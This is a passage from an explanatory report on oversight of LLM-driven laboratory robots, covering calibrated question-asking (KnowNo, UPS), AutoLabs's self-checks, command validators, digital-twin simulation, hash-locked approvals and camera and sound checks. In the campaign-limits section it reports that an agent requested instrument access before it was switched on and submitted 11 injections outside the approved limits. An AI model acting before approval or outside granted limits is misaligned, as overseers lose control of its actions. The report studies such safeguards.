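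A 90 percent guarantee at each step would let errors accumulate over a plan with many steps, so KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences. It gives each sequence the lowest score that any of its correct answers received. The guarantee then covers the complete sequence, but the system usually has to ask more questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes LLMs for robot planning, still follows this procedure.

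### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees only that the right option will be among those it keeps in at least 90 percent of new cases. This means 90 percent of tasks will succeed only if the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen experiment, the plan was right in 87 percent of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76 percent.

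A single wrong survivor is worse than two. If both surviving beakers are wrong, the chemist sees a question that doesn't list the correct beaker and can stop the run. But suppose the chemist meant the right-hand beaker, and the LLM scored it at 0.15 and the left-hand one at 0.80. Only the left-hand beaker would survive, so the system would start the pump without asking, and nobody would have a chance to object.

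The guarantee also depends on the new requests resembling the old ones. A laboratory that calibrated its system on pouring and stirring would need new calibration cases after buying a centrifuge. The LLM also needs a complete description of the bench. If the camera misses a beaker, that beaker won't be among the options, although option E may catch the omission.

Even when all this holds, the 90 percent is an average across instructions. Clear instructions may succeed almost every time while a rare, oddly worded one succeeds much less often, and that one might involve the most dangerous chemical. The figure is also an average across the different sets of calibration cases that could have been used. A threshold set from only 99 cases would typically have a true success rate within about three percentage points of 90. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter internal target to be 99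 percent confident of reaching the promised rate.

### The price of a question

In the kitchen experiment, the robot's plan was right in 62 percent of trials when it never asked questions. KnowNo raised this to 87 percent by asking in 67 percent of trials. A simpler rule kept adding the highest-scoring options until their combined score passed a set level. It also reached 87 percent but asked in 81 percent of trials, so the extra questions were apparently unnecessary.

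A well-calibrated system can still ask many questions. In another experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the LLM knew. With an accepted error rate of 25 percent, KnowNo completed 74 percent of the tasks, compared with 38 percent without help. But it asked for help at 58 percent of steps and at least once in 92 percent of runs, so a chemist would find it hard to leave such a robot unattended.

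In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) criticise KnowNo for assuming that the robot can do whatever the LLM chooses. Their system, UPS, samples ten possible movements and predicts the result of each. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, describes each result in words and scores how well the description fits the instruction. It also scores the option "none of the above". As in KnowNo, the robot acts if a single movement remains and asks if several options do. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot calls a person to correct its movement by teleoperation. UPS can therefore recognise at least some goals that the robot can't reach.

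The way the model produces its scores makes a large difference to how often the robot asks. When Yuan and colleagues had it reason step by step first, it often saw ambiguity where there was none, and the robot asked in nearly 100 percent of cases. It did better when it first listed what the person might mean and then scored each option under each meaning:

$$P(y \mid L) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid L)$$

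*L* is the instruction, *θ* is a possible meaning and *y* is an option. For example, the instruction might be to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side". If all ten sampled movements use the right-hand hole, a model that scores them directly tends to pick that hole with great confidence, while a model that has to consider left-handed people gives some probability to "none of the above". With this scoring, UPS met its target of keeping the correct options in 85 percent of cases and asked fewer questions than with the other scoring methods.

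UPS improved success modestly. In a task of placing a cup in one of two bins, an earlier system without calibration improved on the unaided robot by 45 percentage points when instructions were clear, but only 15 when they were ambiguous. By asking, UPS added another 15 points in the ambiguous cases, or three more successes in 20 trials.

UPS also needed less help than two established methods. In the cup task, people intervened in an average of 6 percent of each run's steps, compared with 10 percent when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16 percent when the robot called for help whenever several copies of its control model disagreed. But the group counted each question as a single step, because answering is easier than steering a robot. This seems fair for someone sitting next to the robot, but less so for a chemist who has to come back from another room.

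A question wastes time if every answer would lead to the same result. For example, the system doesn't need to ask which of two clean, identical beakers to use. Darvish and colleagues point out that the planner could use interchangeable beakers to run steps in parallel. Under KnowNo's basic rule, though, the system would probably ask which beaker to use, because each would score about 0.5 and both would remain as options. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests whether LLMs can learn to ask only when the answer matters.

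KnowNo's error rate also counts every mistake equally, although some laboratory mistakes are much more serious than others. Suppose the chemist takes 20 seconds to answer a question, and using the wrong beaker wastes one 17-minute quinone measurement. If a minute of the chemist's time is worth as much as a minute of the robot's, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above about 2 percent. That threshold would be much lower for a scarce sample or a strong acid, and higher if the answer had to wait until the chemist was back from lunch.

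No published laboratory system appears to use a calibrated rule for deciding when to ask. ORGANA asks its fixed questions, while the agents in EOS and AutoLabs ask when the LLM judges it necessary. Labelling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones, so the labour of calibration is probably not the main obstacle. A more serious difficulty is that research laboratories change their experiments so often that old cases may soon stop resembling new requests. KnowNo also needs the probability of each letter, which not every LLM provider makes available. Yuan and colleagues chose an older Gemini model for scoring partly because it provides these probabilities. Vessel naming might be a good place for a laboratory to start, because there are only a few options and each time a chemist tells ORGANA what a beaker is for, the answer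 could serve as a labelled case.

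## What can be checked and approved before the robots move?

Once the chemist has answered the system's questions, the plan is still only text, so mistakes are very easy to fix. The LLM can review its own plan, ordinary software can do the arithmetic, a validator can compare commands with the hardware's limits, a simulator can test the run, and a person can approve it. ORGANA normally skips human approval. AutoLabs, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State, has some version of all five, and its developers measured several of them separately.

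AutoLabs writes protocols for Big Kahuna, a commercial robot that dispenses chemicals into plates of vials and heats and stirs them. According to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), a scientist and an engineer can take weeks to agree on the steps of an experiment, because the scientist knows the chemistry and the engineer knows the machine.

### The LLM reviews its own plan

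In AutoLabs, the user talks to a supervisor agent, which delegates to five others. The five agents clarify the request, calculate amounts, assign chemicals to vials, choose the heating, stirring and waiting steps, and put the protocol into a fixed format. AutoLabs began as a single agent, but its lead author, Gihan Panapitiya, told R&D World that the LLM tended to lose track of its instructions as a conversation grew longer. Each specialised agent now starts its task from its own set of instructions.

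In a self-check, the LLM reviews its own plan before any person or machine acts on it. In AutoLabs's guided version, the LLM works through seven checks, including whether the units are right, whether the waiting times are long enough for heating and stirring, and whether each vial is on the correct plate. In the unguided version, a single prompt asks the LLM to look for any mistake in the whole protocol. It can revise the protocol up to five times, and stops earlier if it finds nothing to correct.

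Either version of the self-check can catch an error that contradicts the prompt, such as a liquid measured in milligrams. But the check gives the LLM no new information about the laboratory, so it is unlikely to reveal that the user gave the wrong concentration.

### Five experiments and 20 configurations

Panapitiya and colleagues tested AutoLabs on five experiments, for which they had written reference protocols by hand.

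| Experiment | Task | Steps in the reference | Run on the physical robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eight calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol | 6 | Yes |
| 2 | Electrolyte solutions from three lithium salts | 11 | Yes |
| 3 | Imine synthesis with three concentrations of ammonia | 17 | No |
| 4 | Ester synthesis, then dilution into a second set of vials | 21 | No |
| 5 | Ester synthesis with six reaction times | 15 | No |

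The researchers compared 20 configurations of AutoLabs, running each one ten times. The configurations differed in whether AutoLabs used one agent or several, whether it could call calculation tools, and which self-check it used, if any. They also differed in how many of the agents used o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step, instead of GPT-4o. Both are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the error rates are probably out of date, although the kinds of error may not be. No person took part in these runs. Whenever AutoLabs asked a question, a script told it to use its best judgment and proceed.

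One score measures whether the protocol has the right steps:

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{G+R}$$

*G* is the number of steps AutoLabs generated, *R* is the number in the reference, and *M* is the number that match. If AutoLabs generates 19 steps for experiment 3 and 15 of them match steps in the 17-step reference, the score is 30/36, or 0.83, out of a maximum of 1.

The other score, a normalised root-mean-square error, measures whether the vials would contain the right amounts:

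$$\text{nRMSE} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum (x_{\text{gen}} - x_{\text{ref}})^2}}{x_{\text{max}} - x_{\text{min}}}$$

Here *x* is the amount of one chemical in one vial, in the generated protocol or the reference, and *N* is the number of such amounts. The denominator is the range of the reference amounts. A perfect protocol scores 0. A score of 0.03 could mean that every amount is off by 3 percent of the range, or that one in a hundred is off by 30 percent and the rest are exact, and the difference would matter a great deal to a chemist.

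Neither score measures danger. For example, an unnecessary second addition of water lowers F1 about as much as a missing heating step. The reference is also only one of several good protocols. In experiment 3, AutoLabs added the water and ammonia last, so the order of its steps had a correlation of only 0.61 with the reference. When the group rewrote the reference in that equally valid order, the correlation rose to 0.93.

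The choice of model mattered most. Using the reasoning model throughout cut the error in amounts by 75 percent with a single agent and by 83 percent with several. In experiment 2, the other model mistook a 1 percent solution of ethylene carbonate for the pure substance, so the vials would have received about a hundredth of the intended amount. Amounts were most accurate when several reasoning agents used tools and guided self-checks, with a normalized root-mean-square error of about 0.03. The same setup with one agent had the best F1 score, about 0.87.

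Guided self-checks improved the steps. Unguided self-checks reduced the error in amounts by 37 percent in the weakest configuration and by more than half in the others. But they lowered F1, mainly because the LLM split the water into several additions. The total could still be right, but the robot would take longer to add it.

This comparison somewhat favors the unguided check, which always used the reasoning model, even when the agents didn't. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains much of the improvement. But the error also fell by more than half in configurations where every agent already used that model, so a second look at the whole protocol also seems to help.

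Showing the LLM good examples helped less consistently. The group used retrieval to give the clarifying agent validated protocols from three similar experiments. In a configuration without tools or self-checks, the average F1 rose by 0.044. With tools and guided checks, F1 fell by 0.024 and nRMSE rose by 0.028, a substantial increase given that configurations of this type averaged about 0.09. The retrieved protocols may have contained irrelevant or conflicting instructions. Panapitiya and colleagues gave a more favourable account in their 2025 preprint, with F1 gains of 4 to 12 percent in four experiments, but the version published in *Scientific Reports* in June 2026 includes the losses.

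Steps missing from the description are a harder problem. AutoLabs nearly always planned for cooling to 25 °C when the description included it, but left it out about half the time when the description didn't. A chemist might not mention this step because it seems too obvious.

### Arithmetic in ordinary code

AutoLabs's calculation agent can call four Python functions, for example to convert moles into a volume or to find the concentration of a percentage solution. These functions don't make multiplication errors, as an LLM can, but the LLM still chooses the function and supplies its inputs.

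In experiment 3, the LLM passed "ammonia" to a function that needed "28% ammonia", so the function used the wrong concentration. Panapitiya and colleagues don't say what the wrong value was, but the error could be large. A 28 percent solution is about 15 molar, so a 1 mL reaction at 3 molar needs about 200 microlitres of it. If the function used the concentration of pure liquid ammonia, about 40 molar, it would do the arithmetic correctly but return 75 microlitres, and the reaction would run at about 1.1 molar. The tools improved the amounts in experiments 4 and 5 but made them worse in experiment 3.

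Some of the inputs may also come from an LLM without the user noticing. The paper's main text describes functions that take molecular weights from PubChem, a public chemical database, but in the methods section the functions get both molecular weights and densities by querying an LLM. If the LLM gives the wrong density, the function will convert the mass into the wrong volume.

### Limits of the hardware

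AutoLabs keeps most of the Big Kahuna robot's limits, such as vial sizes and permitted settings, in the LLM's prompt. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the LLM will follow them, especially in long conversations. Ordinary code then translates the finished steps into the robot's file format. The robot's software loaded every file for experiments 1 to 4 and had occasional trouble with those for experiment 5.

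A stricter design puts the limits in code that the LLM can't change. In *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026), engineers write each machine's driver as a set of small commands, such as dispensing a given volume. Before a command reaches the machine, PUDA checks that it exists and has all its inputs, and that each value has the right type and lies in the permitted range. An agent can choose among the commands, but it can't rewrite a driver during a run. If it proposes a better driver afterwards, engineers have to review it before the machine uses it.

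Checks like these can reject a heater setting of 800 °C, but they would accept 80 °C even if the heater held an uncapped vial of methanol. In the PUDA paper, Ren and colleagues state that the system doesn't certify that the chemistry is safe or guarantee that every possible command is safe. Several laboratories have used PUDA, but the paper doesn't report how many bad commands it blocked, so the claim that it improves safety still rests on its design.

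### A rehearsal in software

A simulator can catch commands that are valid on their own but fail because of earlier ones, such as drawing 100 microlitres from a well that is already empty.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) presents VERID, a Google system that uses a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory that is updated to match the real one. Before the robot runs a block of commands, VERID copies the twin's current state and runs the block on that copy, tracking volumes, pipette tips, lids, positions and elapsed time. If the block fails, VERID doesn't send it to the robot. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the move, and the agent used seven tips instead.

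The simulator cannot catch errors caused by physical effects that it does not model. In another VERID test, each step of a dilution series should have halved the dye concentration. The commands passed the simulation, but most of the dyes were diluted only 1.4 to 1.5 times at each step. The agent flagged poor mixing as a possible cause. The operator watched the video and saw that the tips were working at the bottom of the wells, where the dense dye settled, and that some were pressed against the plastic. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm, the dilution factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

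The seven-tip solution also caused a volume error that the simulator didn't model. Mixing in the trough left a film of dye inside the tips, which added about 4.9 microlitres to a 12-microlitre transfer. The eighth tip, which had stayed dry, gave noticeably lower readings than the rest. To find the cause, the agent ran a test in which the first tip stayed dry instead, and the low reading moved to that tip.

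A plan can also run without errors in simulation while missing an important step. Panapitiya and colleagues ran all five AutoLabs experiments in Big Kahuna's software without moving the robot's arms. The protocols they ran had apparently been corrected with an expert's help, but the one for experiment 3 still lacked its stirring commands. The robot can carry out a protocol without stirring, so the omission didn't cause an error.

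PNNL's news release reports that AutoLabs translated the experiments successfully in every instance. This is a fair description of the files, but the physical robot completed only experiments 1 and 2, which involve mixing and dissolving without any synthesis. The group's account of these two runs includes no measurements of the vials' final contents.

### What a reviewer has to see

A person can reject a plan because it's bad chemistry, even when it is valid, calculated correctly and physically possible. But the plan has to be in a form that lets the person see the problem.

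In experiment 4, the robot combines three acids with up to four alcohols, in three ratios. This makes 24 reaction vials, each with an acid, an alcohol, a catalyst and water. After heating, the robot moves a sample from each vial to a second set and dilutes it. The whole experiment takes 144 additions and transfers. Each would probably take several machine commands, so a reviewer would have hundreds of lines to read. The table shows part of a page that would be more useful, with amounts calculated from the description the group gave AutoLabs.

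| What the page shows | Entry for experiment 4 | What a chemist can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts | Most concentrated vial of benzoic acid and methanol: 651 mg acid, 108 µL methanol, 100 µL catalyst solution, water to 2 mL | Will everything dissolve? |
| Vessels | 24 reaction vials on plate 1, with caps on before heating; 24 sample vials on plate 2 | Can anything evaporate or end up in the wrong vial? |
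| Temperatures | 80 °C for 30 minutes, then 25 °C before any transfer | Is the heating safe, and does the plate cool down? |
| Irreversible steps | Adding the catalyst, heating, diluting | Where should the robot pause? |

The amounts show a problem in the request itself. This vial would need about 326 grams of benzoic acid per litre, but water dissolves only about 3.4 grams per litre at room temperature and a few tens of grams at 80 °C. Most of the acid would therefore stay undissolved, and a small sample of the liquid would not represent the whole vial. The automatic checks might all miss this, because the amounts match the user's request and the robot can dispense them. A chemist would probably notice the problem if the acid and the water were on the same line, but not if the commands for them were 70 lines apart.

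The caps matter because methanol boils at about 65 °C and would escape from an open vial at 80 °C. The expert who worked with AutoLabs on this experiment didn't notice that it had assigned the caps to the wrong plate, so even an experienced reviewer can overlook such a detail.

An LLM that writes the page can summarise the plan incorrectly, as ORGANA did when its report gave the wrong pH range. It would be safer for ordinary code to calculate the amounts and temperatures directly from the file that the robot will run.

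### Tying the approval to the run

Approval protects the experiment only if the robot runs what the person approved. An agent might try to improve the file after the chemist has read it, or a program that translates the approved steps for the robot might introduce a mistake. AutoLabs users, for example, review the steps in plain language before the robot's file is generated.

One solution is to use a hash to detect any change to the file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single liquid volume in the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

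*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this method. Given a scientific goal, the system designs and sets up its own automated experiments. In the main test, it made cadmium sulphide quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, in a 96-well plate. An operator supplied the initial information and approved the proposed plan. The system then wrote a protocol of 236 commands for a pipetting robot, tested it in a simulator that matched the robot's software version, and recorded the protocol file's hash. The gateway that passed commands to the robot would reject the protocol if its hash had changed. Before starting, the system read the protocol again and checked that the equipment was ready and idle. It then sent the commands one at a time, checking after each that nothing was still moving.

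The hash ensures that the program file stays the same, but not that the program was correct. The operator approved the plan from which the program was written, but Bai and colleagues don't say whether the operator also read the 236 commands. A program that doubled a volume by mistake would still pass the hash check.

The frozen file did not cover the whole experiment. After the pipetting, a robot arm carried out 19 more stages, in which it took the plate to a sealing machine, changed its grip and loaded the plate into an optical reader. The system planned these movements in a digital twin and adjusted them using cameras and other sensors. Freezing every movement in advance would have made little sense, because the plate might be a millimetre out of place. The operator could approve what the arm was supposed to achieve in these stages, but not exactly how it would move.

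The quantum-dot experiment shows that a real laboratory can work with a frozen protocol. Someone would have to try to get an altered file past the lock to find out how secure it is.

In supervised runs, VERID also ties the operator's approval to the script that passed the simulation. Delley and colleagues mention this only briefly and don't report whether an operator ever refused a script. VERID also checks the commands against the current state of the digital twin immediately before the run. This addresses changes that a hash can't detect, such as someone using up the pipette tips after the approval, because the file stays the same. PUDA instead calculates a hash from the project's recorded data, so that people can tell later whether anyone has altered the records.

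### One action, a whole plan or a range of actions

A person could approve every action separately. At ten seconds each, approving the 236 pipetting commands would take about 39 minutes, and the reviewer would see each one out of context. A command to add 50 microlitres of a reagent looks reasonable on its own, even if it duplicates one from twenty commands earlier.

Approving actions one at a time makes more sense for a few actions with serious consequences. A laboratory can set up PUDA so that an agent explains an action and waits for approval before it moves an instrument, applies a voltage, heats a reactor or uses up a sample. Taken literally, this list covers most of what a laboratory robot does, so a laboratory would have to shorten it, perhaps to heating reactors and using up samples it can't replace.

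Approving the whole plan lets a chemist see how the steps fit together, and the system can then check a hash to make sure the robot runs only that plan. But any change needs a new approval. This is acceptable for filling a plate, where all the volumes are known in advance, but works less well when each result determines the next experiment.

A person can instead approve a range of permitted actions and let the agent choose among them. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues tested this in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), using an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. The agent had to find out which of several oxidants produced the most 4,4'-dimethylazobenzene, an organic dye, in a plate with 28 filled wells. A researcher approved the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the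 permitted wells. The researcher had to switch on the agent's access to the instrument separately, and could stop it at any time.

The agent never controlled the instrument directly. Several programs checked each request in turn. Their checks included whether the request was within the approved limits, whether the sample existed and whether the instrument was free. The programs refused 12 requests in the first 52 minutes, including one that the agent made before the researcher had switched on its access. At one point, the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. If every action had needed approval, someone would have had to answer 13 requests during that time.

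These benefits have been demonstrated, though for a fairly harmless action, since a bad injection wastes instrument time and a little of the sample. If the agent had been mixing the oxidants, approving a range of permitted volumes would have been much harder, because two volumes that are each safe alone can be unsafe when combined.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in how the limits worked. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every well measured and to raise the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly into the database, bypassing the approval process. The agent used exactly 20 injections in the campaign, so the original limit would have been enough. The limits also didn't apply to 11 injections that the agent had submitted before the researcher approved the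 campaign.

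## How does the system see whether a step has worked?

While an approved plan runs, much of the software's record of the experiment consists of commands that the machines have reported as finished. Suppose the arm lowers a vial into a rack and opens its gripper, but the vial catches the edge of the hole and falls onto the bench. The software still logs "vial placed", and every later step that needs the vial starts from a false record. ORGANA's planner similarly treats a beaker as washed because the *wash* action has ended.

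*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between commanded, realised and observed conditions. For example, a pump may be commanded to add 5 mL of water but deliver only 4.6 mL because of an air bubble, and a camera may then measure the volume as 4.8 mL. The camera's reading is closer to the true volume than the commanded value is, but it still has an error of 0.2 mL.

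Robots in most self-driving laboratories handle objects without checking the result, according to Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues (2025) in *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories*. They consider this unrealistic because robots misplace things fairly often and people sometimes load supplies in the wrong place.

Cameras can help find objects so that the arm can reach them, check that an action succeeded, and judge the state of the chemistry. ORGANA's vision software does the first and the third. Success at one task is little evidence of success at the others, since a camera that locates a beaker to the millimetre may not show that the beaker is empty.

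### Finding glass on a bench

When ORGANA searches the camera image for a "glass object", its detection model draws a box around each match. A second model traces the object's outline inside the box. The camera also measures the distance to each point in the image, so the software can turn the outline into 3D points and estimate the object's position from them.

Because glass is transparent, the camera often measures the distance to whatever is behind the beaker, which stretches the point cloud away from the camera. ORGANA therefore uses only the closest 10 percent of the points to estimate where the front of the glass is. It also removes isolated points, which reduced the average position error from 4.5 cm to 3.5 cm.

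Darvish and colleagues tested this on 135 images of 17 arrangements, each with four pieces of glassware and a polishing plate. They varied the lighting, the background and the colour of the liquids. To decide whether the model had found an object, they compared its box with the correct one:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area shared by the two boxes}}{\text{total area covered by the two boxes}}$$

When a match required an IoU (intersection over union) of at least 0.5, the model scored 93.9 out of 100 for glassware but only 38.6 for the plate. The score falls when the model misses objects or reports objects that aren't there. For the plate, the model often drew its box around the brown polishing pad instead of the whole fixture. If the pad fills 40 percent of the fixture, the IoU is 0.4, which is too low to count as a match. With a threshold of 0.25, the plate's score rose to 81.4.

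The positions were less accurate than the boxes. The average error was 2.4 cm for the small beaker and 5.1 cm for the large flask. A 50 mL beaker is about 4 cm across, so an arm that relied on that estimate could easily hit the rim. Errors may be smaller on a bench with steady lighting.

Darvish and colleagues chose this detector partly because earlier models for laboratory glassware didn't generalise well to unfamiliar objects. A chemist can describe a new vessel in words instead of collecting training images, although the model may match the words to the wrong part, as it did with the polishing plate. The detector also detected vessels partly hidden behind others. If one vessel hides another completely, the arm has to move the camera to a different angle.

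Printed markers avoid much of this difficulty. Zhou and colleagues, at the University of Liverpool, attach square black-and-white markers to each workstation. LIRA, their vision system for a mobile robot, uses the markers to work out where the arm is relative to the station. Across 100 repeated tests, the average error was about 1.0 mm with a 75 mm marker and 1.5 mm with a 20 mm marker. The laboratory's older method, in which the arm touches a cube fixed to the station, had an error of 0.9 mm but took about 53 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for LIRA.

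In a separate endurance test, the robot used the small markers to move racks and vials between two stations. It completed 600 pickups and insertions over eight hours without a failure. However, a marker only shows the robot where the station is. If someone has knocked the rack out of its holder, the robot will still reach the right place, but the vial won't be there.

### Checking that the rack is in place

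LIRA therefore uses the camera again after the arm has put something down. The robot moves the camera above the rack and sends an image to a vision-language model with a fixed question, such as "Has the white 8-hole rack been placed onto the holder properly?" The model returns true or false and, if false, also returns which way the rack is out of place and whether the robot can correct it.

Zhou and colleagues trained the model on the kinds of racks and plates their robots handle. They moved these out of position by hand, photographed them, and labelled the photographs, using 540 images for training and testing. The table shows how often a small general-purpose model made each judgement correctly before and after this training.

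| Judgement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object in place? | 77.7% | 97.9% |
| Which way is it out of place? | 25.5% | 96.8% |
| Can the robot correct it? | 25.5% | 98.9% |

A conventional image classifier trained on the same images reached 86.3 percent. LIRA's headline accuracy of 97.9 percent appears to be the average of the three figures in the last column. If so, the model got all three judgements right in at most 96.8 percent of images, and a correction depends on all three being right.

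The group then ran 200 tests in two real workflows, again moving racks and plates by hand, and LIRA was right in 97.5 percent of them. Two of the five failures involved a plate for an X-ray instrument, and three involved a rack for a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) instrument, which stood against a cluttered background. Zhou and colleagues also report mistakes with a rack that was almost the same colour as its holder. A differently coloured rack would probably fix this more cheaply than a better model.

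If LIRA reports that a rack has shifted sideways, forwards or backwards, the robot corrects it with a programmed movement, such as a small push, and takes another picture. It repeats this until the model outputs "true". If the rack has rotated, the workflow pauses and the system calls a person. At the NMR instrument and a mass spectrometer, LIRA only reports the error, because the arm has too little room to correct it. These checks are worthwhile even if errors are rare, since a misplaced rack can make the instrument's needle miss the vial or break.

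All the errors in these tests were staged, because the robot never misplaced anything by itself. This makes it hard to predict how the system would behave in daily use. If one placement in 200 went wrong and LIRA were 97.5 percent accurate for both good and bad placements, then in 2,000 placements it would catch nearly all of the 10 real errors but also raise about 50 false alarms. Five out of six alarms would be false, and some would make the robot push a rack that was already in the right place. The second picture should reveal any harm this does, but only if the model reads it correctly.

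A wrong answer is also difficult to recognise, because a vision-language model that misreads an image usually leaves no delay or gap in the log. "The white rack is slightly offset to the back" sounds equally certain whether or not it is true, and LIRA's robot acts on that sentence alone. One remedy would be to score the possible answers, as KnowNo does with instructions, and ask a person to decide when the top scores are close.

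The checks didn't slow the robot down overall. Arm movements in one complete run took 873 seconds with 11 inspections, down from 1,367 seconds in the older version, mainly because LIRA no longer had to touch a cube to find each station. Zhou and colleagues haven't yet demonstrated the whole process from chemical reaction to X-ray measurement.

### When has the solid dissolved?

In ORGANA's solubility experiment, the robot adds a little water to a solid, stirs, and looks at the dish from above. It repeats this until the solid has dissolved. The software finds the circular rim of the dish, takes the smallest square around it, and averages the brightness of the pixels inside. It uses this average as a measure of turbidity, or cloudiness, because undissolved particles scatter light.

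The method is simple and needs no training images, but a shadow or a reflection from a ceiling lamp could change the average brightness even if the liquid stayed the same. About a fifth of a square drawn around a circular dish lies outside the dish, so the bench may also affect the reading.

Darvish and colleagues attribute most of the 7 to 12 percent error in ORGANA's solubility results to pouring. The balance and the motor that tilted the container both responded with a delay and had limited sensitivity and resolution. They list only two runs of the solubility plan, so the exact percentages are based on little data.

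A small excess of water is enough to cause an error of this size. About 10 g of water dissolves 3.6 g of table salt at room temperature. If the robot adds 10.8 g of water, the calculated solubility is 33.3 g per 100 g of water instead of 36 g, or about 7 percent too low. But the same error would occur if the pouring were perfect and the camera recognised the clear solution one small pour too late, so the solubility figures alone can't distinguish the two causes.

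A later experiment makes the pouring explanation more plausible. *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a robot to pour 20 g of water, with three trials each. The pouring method from CLAIRify, which ORGANA also uses, missed the target by an average of 0.87 g, or about 4 percent. The group's own system missed by 0.08 g after practising on 40 pours, during which it adjusted its speed and the point at which it stopped tilting. The group used a different arm and balance from Toronto's, so the 4 percent is only a rough guide to ORGANA's error.

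More complex vision software can separate the liquid from its surroundings before assessing it. ORGANA adapted its brightness measure from HeinSight, a vision system for chemistry. The preprint *Closed-Loop* (2025) describes HeinSight 4.0, which detects the vessel, distinguishes solid, liquid and air, and tracks cloudiness and colour from frame to frame. It is meant to let a laboratory adjust an experiment as a chemist would, for example by heating a solid until it melts.

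### Listening for drops

Cameras are least reliable with a colourless liquid in a transparent container, where reflections and refraction can hide the surface. Wei and colleagues therefore added sound sensing to AgentChemist. A drop landing in a beaker and a gripper closing on a tool both make a noise, whatever the lighting.

AgentChemist represents an experiment as a series of states, with rules for moving from one to the next. A vision-language model uses camera images, pH readings and other sensor data to identify which state the experiment has reached. A second model detects drops from the sound picked up by a contact microphone. If it detects a drop when the robot should be adding one, the experiment can move on. The system treats a drop at any other time as an anomaly. If there is a long silence during an addition, the system tries again or reports it.

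The system also estimates how much liquid the robot has added. One estimate comes from the sound, and another comes from how far the gripper has moved, using a calibration made in advance. Each estimate has a confidence between 0 and 1. The software discards any below 0.6 and averages the rest:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_i V_i}{\sum_i \gamma_i}$$

*Vᵢ* is an estimate of the volume and *γᵢ* is its confidence. Suppose the estimate from the gripper's movement is 1.00 mL, with a confidence of 0.9, and the estimate from sound is 0.80 mL, with a confidence of 0.7. The recorded volume is then 0.91 mL. If the pipette had drawn in air and the sound estimate was right, the recorded volume would be too high, but closer to the true volume than the estimate from movement alone. When the estimates disagree by more than a set tolerance, the software flags the data as doubtful.

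One of the rules could make the record less accurate. If a sensor detects liquid while the system registers the robot as waiting, the software sets that sensor's confidence to zero. This removes false readings from background noise, but it also leaves a real drip out of the recorded volume. The sound monitor should still log the drip as an anomaly, so someone who reads the log could find it.

After an anomaly, AgentChemist may first try a programmed correction, such as pulling back and repositioning the pipette. If the vision model detects an anomaly or receives a report of one, the planner alerts the user and waits for new instructions. Wei and colleagues tested the system on acid–base titration and on weighing granular solids, and report that it ran continuously for eight hours without manual intervention. This is good evidence that the system can run for long periods, but weak evidence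 that its monitors catch errors, because there may have been no errors to catch.

### Checking the next action against the last measurement

LabEvolver, from Peking University, relies more on instruments. It first uses a camera with a depth sensor to identify and locate the objects on the bench. After each action, it updates its description of the laboratory from the available feedback. During pH adjustment, for example, a balance measures the solution's mass and a meter measures its pH. If the arm tips a test tube and nothing comes out, the mass stays the same.

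The LLM then proposes the next action, and a safety gate checks that the command has the right form, fits the current stage of the experiment and is physically possible. For instance, the gate blocks the arm from picking up the pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube. If a check fails, the software blocks the action and records the reason, which the LLM uses to propose another action. Wang and colleagues leave this correction to the LLM rather than a person.

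The group tested whether the system could bring a solution to about pH 5, using three LLMs and four ways of controlling the robot, apparently with one run for each combination. The simplest method, which chose actions directly without reasoning about the feedback, failed with all three LLMs. The other three methods, which used the feedback, succeeded every time. There were only 12 runs, but a chemist would expect this difference, because it's hard to predict exactly how much acid a solution needs.

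The gate blocked an average of six actions per run when LabEvolver had no memory of earlier experiments, and 0.67 when it did. With one of the LLMs, the average without memory was 15. Without the gate, the software would have sent these commands to the robot, although the count doesn't show how many would have caused damage and how many would only have wasted time.

The gate depends on the system describing the laboratory correctly. Mass and pH measurements are useful because they don't depend on how the glass looks, but they reveal only certain mistakes. For example, neither would show that someone had filled the test tube with a different acid of the same strength. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the human-written safety rules may not cover unfamiliar operations or new kinds of failure.

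### Choosing the right action after seeing the result

A robot can recognise what has happened and still do the wrong thing next. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, tests this by scoring the choice of action separately from its execution. In one task, the robot has to bring the load on a balance to 200 g. If the display shows 150 g, it should add a 50 g weight, and if it shows 180 g, it should add 20 g. If a weight misses the pan, the reading doesn't change, so the robot has to base its next action on the reading rather than on what it tried to do.

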